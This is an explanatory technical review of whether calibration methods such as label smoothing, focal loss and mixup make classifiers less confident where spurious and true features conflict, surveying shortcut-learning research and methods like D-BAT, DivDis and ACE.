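| Word strength : mouth strength | Logit ratio | Conflict confidence, plain | Conflict confidence, smoothed | AUROC | Conflict pictures above the threshold |
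|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 : 1 | 0.60 | 0.985 | 0.854 | 0.87 | 58% |
| 3 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.996 | 0.913 | 0.69 | 81% |
| 5 : 1 | 0.92 | 0.998 | 0.938 | 0.58 | 90% |
| 10 : 1 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.52 | 94% |

When the two features are equal, a plain network has confidence 0.5 on the conflict picture and 0.999 on ordinary ones, so confidence separates them perfectly without any softening. When one feature is 10 times the other, confidence barely separates them, with or without softening.

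This illustration makes the strong assumptions that the classifier is linear, both features vary together, and the weights start at zero. If the weights started at other values, training would leave part of those values unchanged, which could shift the balance towards either feature.

The example also assumes ordinary gradient descent. Adam, a popular variant, rescales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Here it would give both weights the same value, so the conflict logit would be half the agreement logit and the AUROC would rise to 0.94. None of the four techniques can produce this improvement in the example.

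### Why one feature tends to win

Deep networks learn their own features, so a technique might change which ones they learn and how evenly they use them. To make them use features more evenly, it would have to overcome their strong tendency to rely on some features more than others.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied networks trained on data with both simple and complex features. It measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. A simple feature might need only one cut, while the classes alternate in five or seven bands along a complex one. When both kinds predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simplest feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. This tendency, called *simplicity bias*, held across several architectures and optimisers, and with common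 regularisers such as dropout.

In one dataset, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the photograph half of each test image with a random one, so about half of the images paired a digit with the wrong vehicle. The distribution of logits barely changed. Lower confidence on the conflicting images would have shifted it, so the networks' confidence evidently carried almost no information about the conflict. Shah and colleagues list this as one of the main dangers of simplicity bias, and they argue that a network should be confident only when all the predictive features agree.

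Networks can rely on a simple feature even when complex ones are more accurate. In another test, the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and the complex ones were always right. Small networks still relied on it and scored about 95% on new data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined this bias more rigorously for networks with one hidden layer.

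LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that one feature can crowd out another. In their data, each input is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label is positive if the first two entries differ and negative if they match, a rule known as XOR. The third entry agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. A network can use the third entry on its own, but it has to combine the first two to learn the XOR rule.

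The weights on the third entry grow exponentially early in training. The network soon classifies most examples correctly with a large logit, which shrinks the gradients from those examples. The network relies on the same gradients to learn the XOR rule, so it almost stops learning it. If exceptions are rare enough, accuracy on conflict inputs tends to zero as the lists get longer, even when the network trains for as long as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. Typical conflict inputs then get logits as large as those of agreement inputs with the same third entry, so confidence doesn't distinguish the two kinds of input.

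With more exceptions, the XOR rule can catch up. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a simplified network with one neuron, in which the shortcut settles at a confidence of $1-\varepsilon$ when the share of exceptions is $\varepsilon$. The XOR feature then grows at the rate

$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is about 0.40 for 10% exceptions, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the exceptions disappear. In simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons learned XOR while others kept the shortcut.

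### Penalising large logits

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) describes a similar mechanism in more general terms. When a network learns one feature quickly, the examples with that feature soon have a low loss, which leaves little gradient for learning their other features. For a simplified two-class network with two interacting features, the paper proves that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's response to the weaker one.

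Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, adds a penalty on large logits to the cross-entropy:

$$\log(1+e^{-z})+\frac{\mu}{2}z^2,$$

where $z$ is the logit in favour of the labelled class and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The intuition is that a network can reduce the loss on a difficult example in two ways. It can become more confident in a feature it already uses, or it can learn a new one. The first option also raises the logits of other examples with the old feature, and the penalty makes that costly.

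This is the best argument that softening might help, because label smoothing also penalises large logits, though in proportion to $z$ instead of $z^2$.

In the two-feature example, though, the logit penalty fails for the same reason as the other techniques. At $\mu=0.1$, confidence is 0.84 on agreement pictures and 0.79 on conflict pictures, and the logit ratio is still 80%. Pezeshki and colleagues define features as independent directions of variation in the network's response to the training data. When the word and the mouth always change together, they are a single feature by that definition, so the penalty cannot decouple them.

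Pezeshki and colleagues had better results on partially confounded data. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained networks to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They made a quarter of the labels wrong, and the colour agreed with the label on 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.9% with plain cross-entropy to 67.2%, compared with a ceiling of 75%.

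Pezeshki and colleagues also tested images that had a colour but no digit. Both networks scored 9.4%, which suggests that both had learned to use colour. The entropy of the plain network's predictions was 0.00, meaning complete certainty, while the penalised network's was 0.41. The penalised network had evidently come to rely on more than colour. But this comparison doesn't show how well confidence would separate conflict inputs from agreement inputs, because a missing digit doesn't conflict with the colour, and the penalty lowers confidence on ordinary images too. The researchers also chose the penalty's settings using the test images, and they caution that the result is only a probe of what the method can do.

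### Why even logits can remove the warning

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accept that the penalty works but dispute the explanation. They built a dataset with two useful features and many columns of random noise. One feature always gives the right label, while the other, the shortcut, is ten times as large but agrees with the label on only 90% of examples. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy fitted all 1,000 training examples but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had relied on the shortcut for most training examples and used the noise to memorise the exceptions.

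Puli and colleagues trace this to how cross-entropy treats large logits. Over long training, it tends towards the smallest weights that give every example at least some minimum logit in favour of its label, which allows examples that fit the shortcut to have much larger logits than the exceptions. They instead recommend losses that fall until the logit reaches a certain value and then rise, which pushes all the logits towards that value. They prove that if a linear classifier gives every example the same logit in favour of its label, it uses only the reliable feature, provided there are more examples than input dimensions. Relying on a shortcut that is sometimes wrong would make the logits uneven.

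Label smoothing also fits their description of a suitable loss, although they tested four others, including the penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues. That penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. Pezeshki and colleagues had reported a much larger gain on the photographs, from 40.4% to 83.2%, so better settings for plain training may account for much of the difference. Another reason for caution is that the best methods on one benchmark of this kind often do poorly on another (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*).

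As with focal loss on Waterbirds, the penalty would not produce a warning even if it worked completely. The ideal classifier of Puli and colleagues gives conflict and agreement inputs the same logit in favour of their labels, so it is equally confident on both. With plain training, the two features partly cancel on conflict inputs, so their logits are typically closer to zero than those of agreement inputs. The penalty would remove this difference in confidence.

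Under complete confounding, the labels support both features equally, and the push towards even logits instead favours whichever feature varies less in strength, as mixup does. The HappyFaces example shows this when the word is still three times as prominent as the mouth, but the two strengths vary independently, each between 0.5 and 1.5 times its usual value.

Label smoothing pulls every training logit towards 2.94. Averaging the two equally variable features keeps the logits closest to this value, just as averaging two equally noisy measurements reduces the error. The mouth and the word then contribute equally despite their different prominence, and they cancel when they conflict. Plain cross-entropy has no target logit, and after long training with it, the word contributes nine times as much as the mouth, as it did when the features varied together.

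| How the features vary | AUROC, plain training | AUROC, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Together, 0.5 to 1.5 times | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Independently, both 0.5 to 1.5 times | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Independently, word 0.9 to 1.1 times, mouth 0.5 to 1.5 times | 0.92 | 0.82 |

In the second row, label smoothing separates the two kinds of picture completely, although the training set contains no conflict pictures. In the third, the lettering is much more consistent than the smiles. Label smoothing then makes the word contribute about 25 times as much as the mouth, compared with 16 times for plain training, and the separation gets worse. (The plain figure is higher here than in the second row because steady lettering makes even a small contribution from the mouth noticeable.)

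Label smoothing can therefore change the balance between concepts, but the direction depends on which concept is more consistent, not on whether the two will later conflict. In the second row, gradient descent adjusts the balance roughly 70 times as slowly as it raises the overall logit, so a short training run would achieve little of the gain. These figures are all for linear classifiers, in which both features are available from the start. In a deep network, simplicity bias might prevent one of the features from forming.

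### Midpoint Mixup

Mixup has the strongest theoretical case. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies a version that always blends two examples equally and gives the blend a 50-50 label. In the paper's simplest setting, each of many classes has two features of its own, with strengths $\beta$ and $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ varies from example to example between 0.1 and 0.9.

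Suppose a linear network multiplies the two features of each class by weights $p$ and $q$. An example's logit for its own class is $\beta p+(1-\beta)q$. In an equal blend of examples from two classes, each class gets half of its own example's logit. Matching the 50/50 label requires these halves to be equal for every pair, including pairs with different values of $\beta$. The logit therefore cannot depend on $\beta$, so $p$ must equal $q$. Ordinary cross-entropy does not require this and can approach zero even if $q=0$.

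Chidambaram and colleagues extend this argument to a simple nonlinear network with many classes and noisy images. They prove that ordinary training very probably learns only one of the two features for almost every class, while Midpoint Mixup learns both for every class. Both networks classify all their training examples correctly.

If the network gives both features equal weight, a conflict should lower its confidence. An input with one feature from each of two classes, both equally strong, would get the same logit for both classes and a confidence of at most 0.5. But the nonlinear theorem does not guarantee equal weights. It counts a feature as learned if the network still classifies examples correctly when the other feature is absent. A network could meet this condition and still classify by one feature whenever the two conflict.

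The strengths also need to vary. If $\beta$ were 0.75 in every example, the blends would fix only the value of $0.75p+0.25q$, and a network could satisfy them with $q=0$. This happens in the (3, 1) example, where blending leaves the balance unchanged. Real faces and captions vary in strength, but there is no reason for bolder lettering to come with fainter smiles.

To test the theory, Chidambaram and colleagues attached a second image to every training image as extra colour channels. Each class was always paired with the same other class, so either image was enough to predict the label. They scaled the two images by $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$, with $\gamma$ chosen at random. At test time they replaced the second image with zeros. These are the error rates.

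| Training | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.6% | 27.8% | 69.3% |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Standard mixup, every $\lambda$ equally likely | 9.7% | 18.5% | 53.4% |

Both forms of mixup made the networks better at using the original image alone, which suggests that they relied on the two images more evenly. However, Chidambaram and colleagues report only errors, not confidence, and a blank second image doesn't conflict with the first. The result also depended on keeping the two images in separate channels. When they added the second image on top of the first, which is closer to lettering across a face, test errors rose to near-random levels and they could not compare the methods.

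*The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (2023) extends the theory by proving that mixup learns rare features, those that appear in only a few examples, better than ordinary training does. It attributes most of the benefit to the early stages of training. A mouth that appears in every picture isn't rare, though, so this advantage doesn't obviously carry over to complete confounding.

### What researchers have measured

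Most tests of logit penalties and Midpoint Mixup measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether a network is less confident on conflict inputs than on agreement inputs.

Shah and colleagues recorded logits on conflict inputs under plain training, and one confidence figure can be worked out from *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Park, Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on top of ten fixed image representations, using handwritten digits drawn with textures that matched the label, then tested them on digits with the wrong texture. When the texture always matched in training, the classifiers followed it on 97.5% of the conflict images and named the digit correctly on 0.5%.

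Park and colleagues report a combined score of 2.930 on conflict images, which is the sum of the ECE, the error rate (0.995) and the share of texture choices (0.975). Subtracting the last two leaves an ECE of 0.960. Since accuracy was close to zero, average confidence must have been about 0.96. The classifiers were almost certain of the texture's label even though the digit's shape contradicted it.

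They also trained whole networks on photographs with textures laid over them. They first trained some networks on images whose textures matched the label only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. These networks classified just 7% of conflict images by texture. That rose to 83% after one pass through data in which texture was a strong shortcut, and to 100% after 48 passes. So a later stage of training can remove a balance between concepts that an earlier stage established.

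Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, measured confidence in a related case. They grouped the digits 1 to 9 into three classes, gave each class its own colour and trained three networks on the same data. They tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes. When the colour matched the class in at least 95% of training images, each network was almost fully confident on most of the zeros, but the three networks disagreed about the class. When the training images had no colours, the networks' confidence varied much more from zero to zero. The zeros are unfamiliar inputs rather than conflict inputs, but the results show that a network can be almost certain of a class even when that class changes from one training run to the next.

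## What do experiments show about calibrated models that rely on shortcuts?

Researchers have rarely measured confidence on conflict inputs, but many experiments on calibrated networks offer indirect evidence. Researchers have tested whether calibrated confidence identifies a network's mistakes, whether calibration holds when the data change, and whether well-calibrated networks rely less on shortcuts.

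### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with plain cross-entropy, mixup, label smoothing or focal loss, three times each. They measured how well confidence ranked right predictions above wrong ones. The averages for ResNet110, a 110-layer network, were as follows.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 mistakes above the threshold | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
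|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 94.3% | 0.901 | 43.3% | 0.849 |
| Mixup | 94.7% | 0.862 | 40.7% | 0.846 |
| Label smoothing | 93.9% | 0.814 | 46.0% | 0.824 |
| Focal loss | 93.9% | 0.907 | 41.4% | 0.846 |

The AUROC here compares right predictions with wrong ones, and the threshold accepts 95% of the right ones.

The techniques improved calibration. On CIFAR-100, focal loss cut this network's ECE from 15.0% to 5.7%, but its AUROC hardly changed. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC for every network on both datasets. In the earlier conference version of the study, Zhu and colleagues also tested ConvMixer, a newer design, on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.920 with plain training, 0.913 with focal loss, 0.903 with mixup and 0.860 with label smoothing.

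In the threshold column, mixup let through slightly fewer mistakes than plain training, despite its lower AUROC. The two measures can disagree because the threshold depends only on the least confident predictions, while the AUROC covers the whole ranking. A rough calculation from the table suggests that the mistakes that pass the threshold rank below about 80% of correct predictions in confidence after plain training, but below only about 70% after mixup. So mixup might suit someone who reviews the least confident few percent of predictions, while plain training might suit someone who acts only on the most confident ones. Label smoothing did worse on both measures.

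Zhu and colleagues tested temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, where their ResNet110 had a baseline AUROC of 0.908. A temperature fitted on held-out images lowered the AUROC to 0.892. One fitted on the test images, which no real user could do, raised it to 0.909. The other two networks followed the same pattern, and the changes on CIFAR-100 were smaller. With ten or more classes, a temperature can reorder predictions, but it helped little here.

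Training can improve both calibration and ranking. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks so that small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and averaged the weights from late in training. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the ECE of ResNet110 from 3.8% to 0.5% and raised its AUROC from 0.901 to 0.941. They suggest that such networks rely less on spurious features. That would matter a good deal for concept ambiguity, but these benchmarks don't test whether the networks do rely less on them.

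### Calibration loss and grouping loss

Zhu and colleagues explain the gap between calibration and ranking with a standard decomposition of the loss. Let $S$ be the network's predicted probabilities for an input, $C$ the actual frequencies of the labels among all inputs that get the same prediction, and $Q$ the true probabilities for that particular input. For cross-entropy and other strictly proper losses, the expected loss splits into three parts:

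$$\mathbb{E}[d(S,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(S,C)]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(C,Q)]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(Q,Y)]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

Here $Y$ is the label and $d$ measures how far one distribution is from another (for cross-entropy, $d$ is the KL divergence). The calibration part is large if, say, predictions made with confidence 0.9 are right only 80% of the time. The grouping part is large if the network gives the same prediction to inputs whose true probabilities of being "happy" differ. The last part comes from randomness in the labels, and no classifier can remove it.

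The imaginary Waterbirds classifier that uses only the background has an average cross-entropy of 0.169 on the training mixture. It is perfectly calibrated on these data, so its calibration loss is zero. If every photograph shows the bird clearly enough to determine the label, the irreducible loss is also zero. The entire 0.169 is then grouping loss, which only a classifier that uses information about the bird can reduce.

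Zhu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing improved calibration in their experiments but increased the grouping loss. They argue that the popular techniques lower confidence on all examples, which erases information about which ones are hard.

Grouping loss can also be zero under complete confounding, so it may not show whether a network detects ambiguity. For example, a HappyFaces network might rely only on the word. Every training picture marked HAPPY has the label "happy", so pictures that get the same prediction also have the same true label. If the network is fully confident, all three parts of the loss are zero on such data. A smiling face marked SAD would contribute to the loss only if someone added it to the data.

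### Mistakes are not the same as conflicts

The CIFAR results concern ordinary errors, and only some of those involve conflicting concepts. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) distinguishes two situations in which a classifier makes confident mistakes. In one example, a standard model labels a ship "automobile" because it was photographed near a road. In the other, a sailboat looks like an aeroplane from a distance. The first picture is a conflict input because the ship's shape and its surroundings indicate different classes, whereas the second is merely hard to make out. An AUROC for detecting mistakes covers both kinds of error, so a technique could raise it by handling look-alikes better while doing nothing for conflicts. That AUROC also depends on which concept the labels follow, unlike an AUROC for separating conflict inputs from agreement inputs.

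*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) examined five datasets with known shortcuts, where networks do well on average but poorly on groups for which the shortcut fails. Answering only when confidence was high raised average accuracy on all five. Even where this helped the worst group, it tended to help other groups more. The worst group's accuracy was also much lower than under a hypothetical reference that had the same average accuracy at every threshold but took no account of groups. These results suggest that low confidence may not reliably identify examples where the shortcut fails, although accuracy among accepted predictions still depends on which concept supplies the labels.

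### What happens when the data shift

Calibration might matter more when a network is used under new conditions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks and tested them on data that differed naturally from the training data, such as X-rays from other scanners, tissue slides with other stains and wildlife photographs from other places. They compared plain cross-entropy with label smoothing, focal loss and entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over the classes, but they did not include mixup.

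Some of their results favour the techniques. Networks trained from scratch with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks, before any post-hoc correction. On two of these tasks, their ECE was half that of plain networks. Accuracy was similar. Neither method was as reliable alone. The combination also did best on six of the eight tasks when the researchers started from large pretrained models.

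Correcting the networks after training, with temperature scaling or a similar method, largely removed the advantage. No training loss then consistently beat plain cross-entropy. For single networks, the best approach under shift was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out images used for the correction, about one for every ten. This helped even when the task was reading mammograms.

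The likely reason is the same as in the earlier example of fitting a temperature at different accuracies. A network can't classify a texture correctly when no class fits it, so including textures should favour a higher temperature. The lower confidence is closer to the network's accuracy at a hospital where it makes more mistakes. On several tasks, the correction also made calibration worse on data like the training data, as one would expect if it lowers confidence broadly. Two of the tasks, tissue slides and chest X-rays, have only two classes, so a higher temperature does not change which images a doctor would check first.

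Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the model's internal representations of it lie from those of familiar images. In principle this could respond to a conflict, because a smiling face marked SAD might lie far from every training picture in a layer that still records both mouth and word. The method helped a lot on mammograms, made some corrections worse on tissue slides and had little effect on several other tasks. But none of the shifts in these tests isolates a conflict between two concepts. A change of hospital can alter image quality, the mix of patients and the reliability of a shortcut together, and the ECE averages over all these effects.

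### Why a calibrated network may need the shortcut

A network can look trustworthy on familiar data while relying on a shortcut. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023), an ordinary Waterbirds classifier had 96.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.4% on data with the same mixture as the training set, so someone who required 95% accuracy could have accepted every prediction.

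In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) argue that there is a reason why calibrated models rely on shortcuts. They studied classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so the drain predicts the diagnosis without being a sign of the disease. In the training data, 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 25% of the others did. If the two groups are equally common, 75% of X-rays with a drain show a collapsed lung, compared with 25% of those without. So when the lungs themselves are hard to read, a classifier calibrated on such data should report a higher risk if there is a drain.

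Their remedy is to recalibrate X-rays with and without drains separately, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. If $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ with the disease and $\pi^*$ the common share, the odds of disease change by a fixed factor:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}.$$

With $\pi^*=0.5$, this divides the odds by 3 when there is a drain and multiplies them by 3 when there is none. A risk of 0.9 with a drain becomes 0.75, and a risk of 0.1 without one becomes 0.25.

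Kina and Petersen tested an ordinary network on X-rays in which the healthy patients had drains and the diseased patients did not. Its AUROC for telling diseased patients from healthy ones was 0.23, far worse than guessing, because it relied mostly on the drain. Fitting separate recalibration curves to X-rays with and without drains raised this to 0.73, whereas a single temperature would have left it at 0.23. However, this correction requires knowing whether each new X-ray contains a drain, and it lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on X-rays in which only the diseased patients had drains. The test set had only 100 images.

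The labels had already made the disease the target, so this experiment is about diagnosis rather than warning of a conflict. But it undermines the idea that a calibrated network must have learned the right concept.

### The Reliability Paradox

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) make the stronger claim that better-calibrated language models tend to rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five older models (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ALBERT and BART) on eight text classification tasks and compared ECE with shortcut use.

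To count shortcuts, they found the three words or punctuation marks that contributed most to each prediction. They also listed the 5% of words most strongly associated with each label in the dataset. A prediction counted as shortcut-based if its most influential words appeared on the list for the predicted label. More than 50% of predictions met this criterion for every model on every task.

This definition is broad enough to include the word "awesome" in "This is awesome!", which Bihani and Rayz give as an example of a shortcut even though it is a good reason to call the sentence positive. They distinguish such words from punctuation and function words, which they consider less reliable cues, but the overall share includes both. A model that classifies film reviews using sensible cues would therefore have a high share.

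The claimed relationship is also weak in their figures. If more shortcut use went with better calibration, the correlation between shortcut share and ECE across the five models would be negative. The last column below gives that correlation for each task, calculated from their published results.

| Task | Shortcut share | ECE | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 51–67% | 0.11–0.22 | −0.74 |
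| SST-2 (film reviews) | 84–89% | 0.44–0.47 | −0.43 |
| Sentiment (tweets) | 73–85% | 0.02–0.09 | −0.31 |
| Irony (tweets) | 72–86% | 0.14–0.35 | +0.21 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 68–79% | 0.03–0.11 | +0.24 |
| Hate (tweets) | 92–95% | 0.36–0.48 | +0.32 |
| TREC (types of question) | 85–97% | 0.02–0.39 | +0.40 |
| AG News (news topics) | 92–97% | 0.01 | none |

Three tasks fit the claim, four show the opposite pattern, and on AG News all five models have the same ECE to two decimal places. With only five models per task, chance could easily produce any of these correlations.

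Bihani and Rayz base their conclusion on a different number, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) divided by the percentage of shortcut-based predictions. They treat a low ratio as a sign of heavy shortcut use, but a model can also get a low ratio by performing badly. On the irony task, RoBERTa has a ratio of 0.40 and DeBERTa 0.75, although a slightly lower percentage of RoBERTa's predictions are shortcut-based. The difference comes from their F1 scores, which work out to about 34 and 65 respectively.

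Some of the ECE values are puzzling too. On SST-2, DeBERTa has an ECE of 0.47 and an F1 score of about 95. If a model is right about 95% of the time, overconfidence can contribute at most 0.05 to its ECE, so the rest would have to come from extreme underconfidence. Alternatively, the calculation may have used the probability of one fixed class instead of the predicted class. That would inflate the ECE on the four two-class tasks (CoLA, SST-2, Irony and Hate), where most of the values are high, but the paper doesn't settle the question.

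The comparison between AG News and Hate is more persuasive. Models used shortcuts for about 95% of predictions on AG News and 94% on Hate, but the ECE was 0.01 on AG News and averaged 0.42 on Hate. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts were mostly right on AG News and more often wrong on Hate. Even allowing for doubts about the two-class figures, the AG News result shows that a model can rely heavily on label-associated words and still have a tiny ECE. It doesn't show that calibrating a model makes it rely on them more, because Bihani and Rayz compared different models and did not apply any of the four techniques.

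### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have applied these techniques under complete confounding and then compared confidence on agreement and conflict inputs. Vashisht and colleagues came close when they trained a network with label smoothing on completely confounded Waterbirds, but they reported only accuracy.

The coloured-digit experiment by Wimmer and colleagues is close in another way, because the networks' confidence is known. In one training set, the colour matched the class in every image. Networks trained on it classified only 41% of uncoloured digits from 1 to 9 correctly, compared with 97% for networks trained without colour. But an uncoloured digit only lacks the shortcut. The networks disagreed on uncoloured zeros, but they may not disagree on a digit in the wrong colour, because each could rely on the colour and give the same confident answer. Wimmer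 and colleagues point out that networks can share a shortcut without disagreeing. When they replaced the full colouring with a single coloured pixel, the networks disagreed less, and with longer training they began to agree.

There is some theoretical reason to expect a faint signal of concept ambiguity even from plain training. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear classifier with two strongly correlated features. The training points lie along a diagonal, and the classifier's boundary cuts across it, through the regions where the features disagree. Points in those regions are therefore closer to the boundary on average, so the classifier is less certain about them on average, though it is still confidently wrong about many. The paper proves the average result for a linear classifier with normally distributed data.

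Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues use this by averaging uncertainty over the images from one source, such as a camera or a region. Averaging can make a weak signal usable. In the two-feature example where the word is three times as prominent as the mouth, the AUROC for single pictures is only 0.69, but the average size of the logit over 100 pictures would almost always distinguish a batch of conflict pictures from a batch of agreement pictures. Averaging doesn't help if the network ignores the mouth altogether, as the networks of Shah and colleagues seem to have ignored the photographs beneath the digits.

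The missing experiment would take little compute. Researchers could use HappyFaces, Waterbirds-100% or the textured digits of Park and colleagues, and keep all conflict pictures out of training and tuning. They would train networks from the same starting weights with plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, focal loss and mixup, then fit a temperature to each on held-out agreement pictures. For each network, they would measure the AUROC between agreement and conflict pictures and the share of conflict pictures above the 95% threshold, and compare both with the figures for the plain network. On Waterbirds, they should also make these comparisons separately for each background.

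The researchers could usefully vary how prominent each feature is and how much it varies between pictures, because the linear examples predict that label smoothing helps in some of these conditions and hurts in others. They should also record which concept each network follows on conflict pictures, because a technique that switched a network from the word to the mouth could completely change its accuracy without changing its confidence. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, the sampling error in the AUROC would be only about 0.01. Most of the uncertainty would come from differences between training runs, so each condition would need many runs.

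## What extra information does lower confidence where concepts conflict?

That experiment would show whether any of the four techniques happens to produce a warning. Other methods are designed to produce one or to remove the underlying ambiguity, and each relies on information that a completely confounded training set lacks.

### New pictures without labels

Suppose the builders of the HappyFaces classifier collect new, unlabeled pictures before deploying it. Some show smiling faces with the word SAD written on them. The builders don't know which pictures these are and haven't decided what the right label is. The pictures are still informative, because classifiers that fit the training labels equally well can give different predictions for them.

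Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, turn this into a training method called D-BAT. They train one classifier in the usual way, and simplicity bias will probably lead it to a single feature, say the word. They then train another classifier on the same labels, but add a penalty for agreeing with the word classifier on the new pictures. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to "happy", the penalty on each new picture is

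$$-\log\bigl(p_1(1-p_2)+(1-p_1)p_2\bigr).$$

Suppose the word classifier gives "happy" a probability of 0.01 on a smiling face marked SAD. The penalty is 3.92 if the new classifier also gives "happy" a probability of 0.01, but 0.02 if it gives 0.99. Using the mouth is one way to get the lower penalty while still fitting the training labels.

The penalty has no effect if the original classifier already combines the two features evenly, because $p_1$ is then 0.5 on the conflict picture and the penalty equals $\log 2$ whatever $p_2$ is. Daniels and colleagues attribute D-BAT's poor results on datasets where neither concept is much simpler than the other to this kind of in-between solution.

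D-BAT also penalises agreement on *every* new picture, including smiling faces marked HAPPY, where the two concepts ought to agree. DivDis, the method of Lee and colleagues, instead pushes the classifiers' predictions towards statistical independence, so that across the new pictures one classifier's prediction doesn't help predict the other's. This rules out a useless solution in which one classifier copies the other but reverses its answers on the new pictures, so that they always disagree while using the same feature. But the mouth and the word are independent only in certain mixtures of pictures. If happy and sad are equally common for both features, independence requires exactly half of the new pictures to be conflict pictures.

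### Disagreeing on only some of the pictures

ACE, the "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation" of Daniels, Armstrong and their co-authors, asks for disagreement on only part of the new data. The user sets a lower bound on the share of conflict inputs. With 100 new pictures and a bound of 10%, ACE selects five pictures for each direction of disagreement. Set $A$ contains the five with the highest $p_1(1-p_2)$, the probability that classifier 1 predicts "happy" and classifier 2 predicts "sad". Set $B$ contains the five with the highest $(1-p_1)p_2$. With $k$ pictures in each set, the loss on the new data is

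$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in A}\bigl[-\log p_1-\log(1-p_2)\bigr]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in B}\bigl[-\log(1-p_1)-\log p_2\bigr].$$

ACE adds this to the ordinary cross-entropy of both classifiers on the labelled pictures. The unselected pictures add nothing to the loss, so the classifiers can agree on them without penalty.

Small differences between the classifiers can grow in this way. Suppose that early in training, for a smiling face marked SAD, classifier 1 gives "happy" a probability of 0.05 and classifier 2 gives it 0.20. The product $(1-p_1)p_2$ is then 0.19. For an ordinary "sad" picture with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03, the product is about 0.03. The smiling face therefore enters set $B$, and the loss pushes classifier 2 towards "happy" on it. ACE repeats the selection at every step, usually starting with a bound of zero and raising it gradually.

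When only 10% of the new pictures are conflict pictures, the three methods treat the pair of classifiers we want differently. One classifier follows the mouth and the other follows the word, each with confidence 0.99. D-BAT penalises this pair by 3.92 on every agreement picture. DivDis also penalises it, because the two predictions match 90% of the time. ACE gives it almost no loss, provided the bound is no higher than 10%.

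Daniels and colleagues proved a general version of this. The correct pair has the lowest possible loss under ACE whenever the bound holds, under DivDis only at one rate of conflict, and under D-BAT only if every new input is a conflict input. They also tested the methods on six completely confounded datasets while varying the share of conflict inputs. DivDis had its best results at 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE with a bound of 50% beat both when the share was 50% or higher but did poorly below that.

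### Results on Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues also used the original Waterbirds, where confounding is partial. They gave both classifiers only bird labels, then measured how well one recognised birds and how well the other recognised backgrounds.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
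| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
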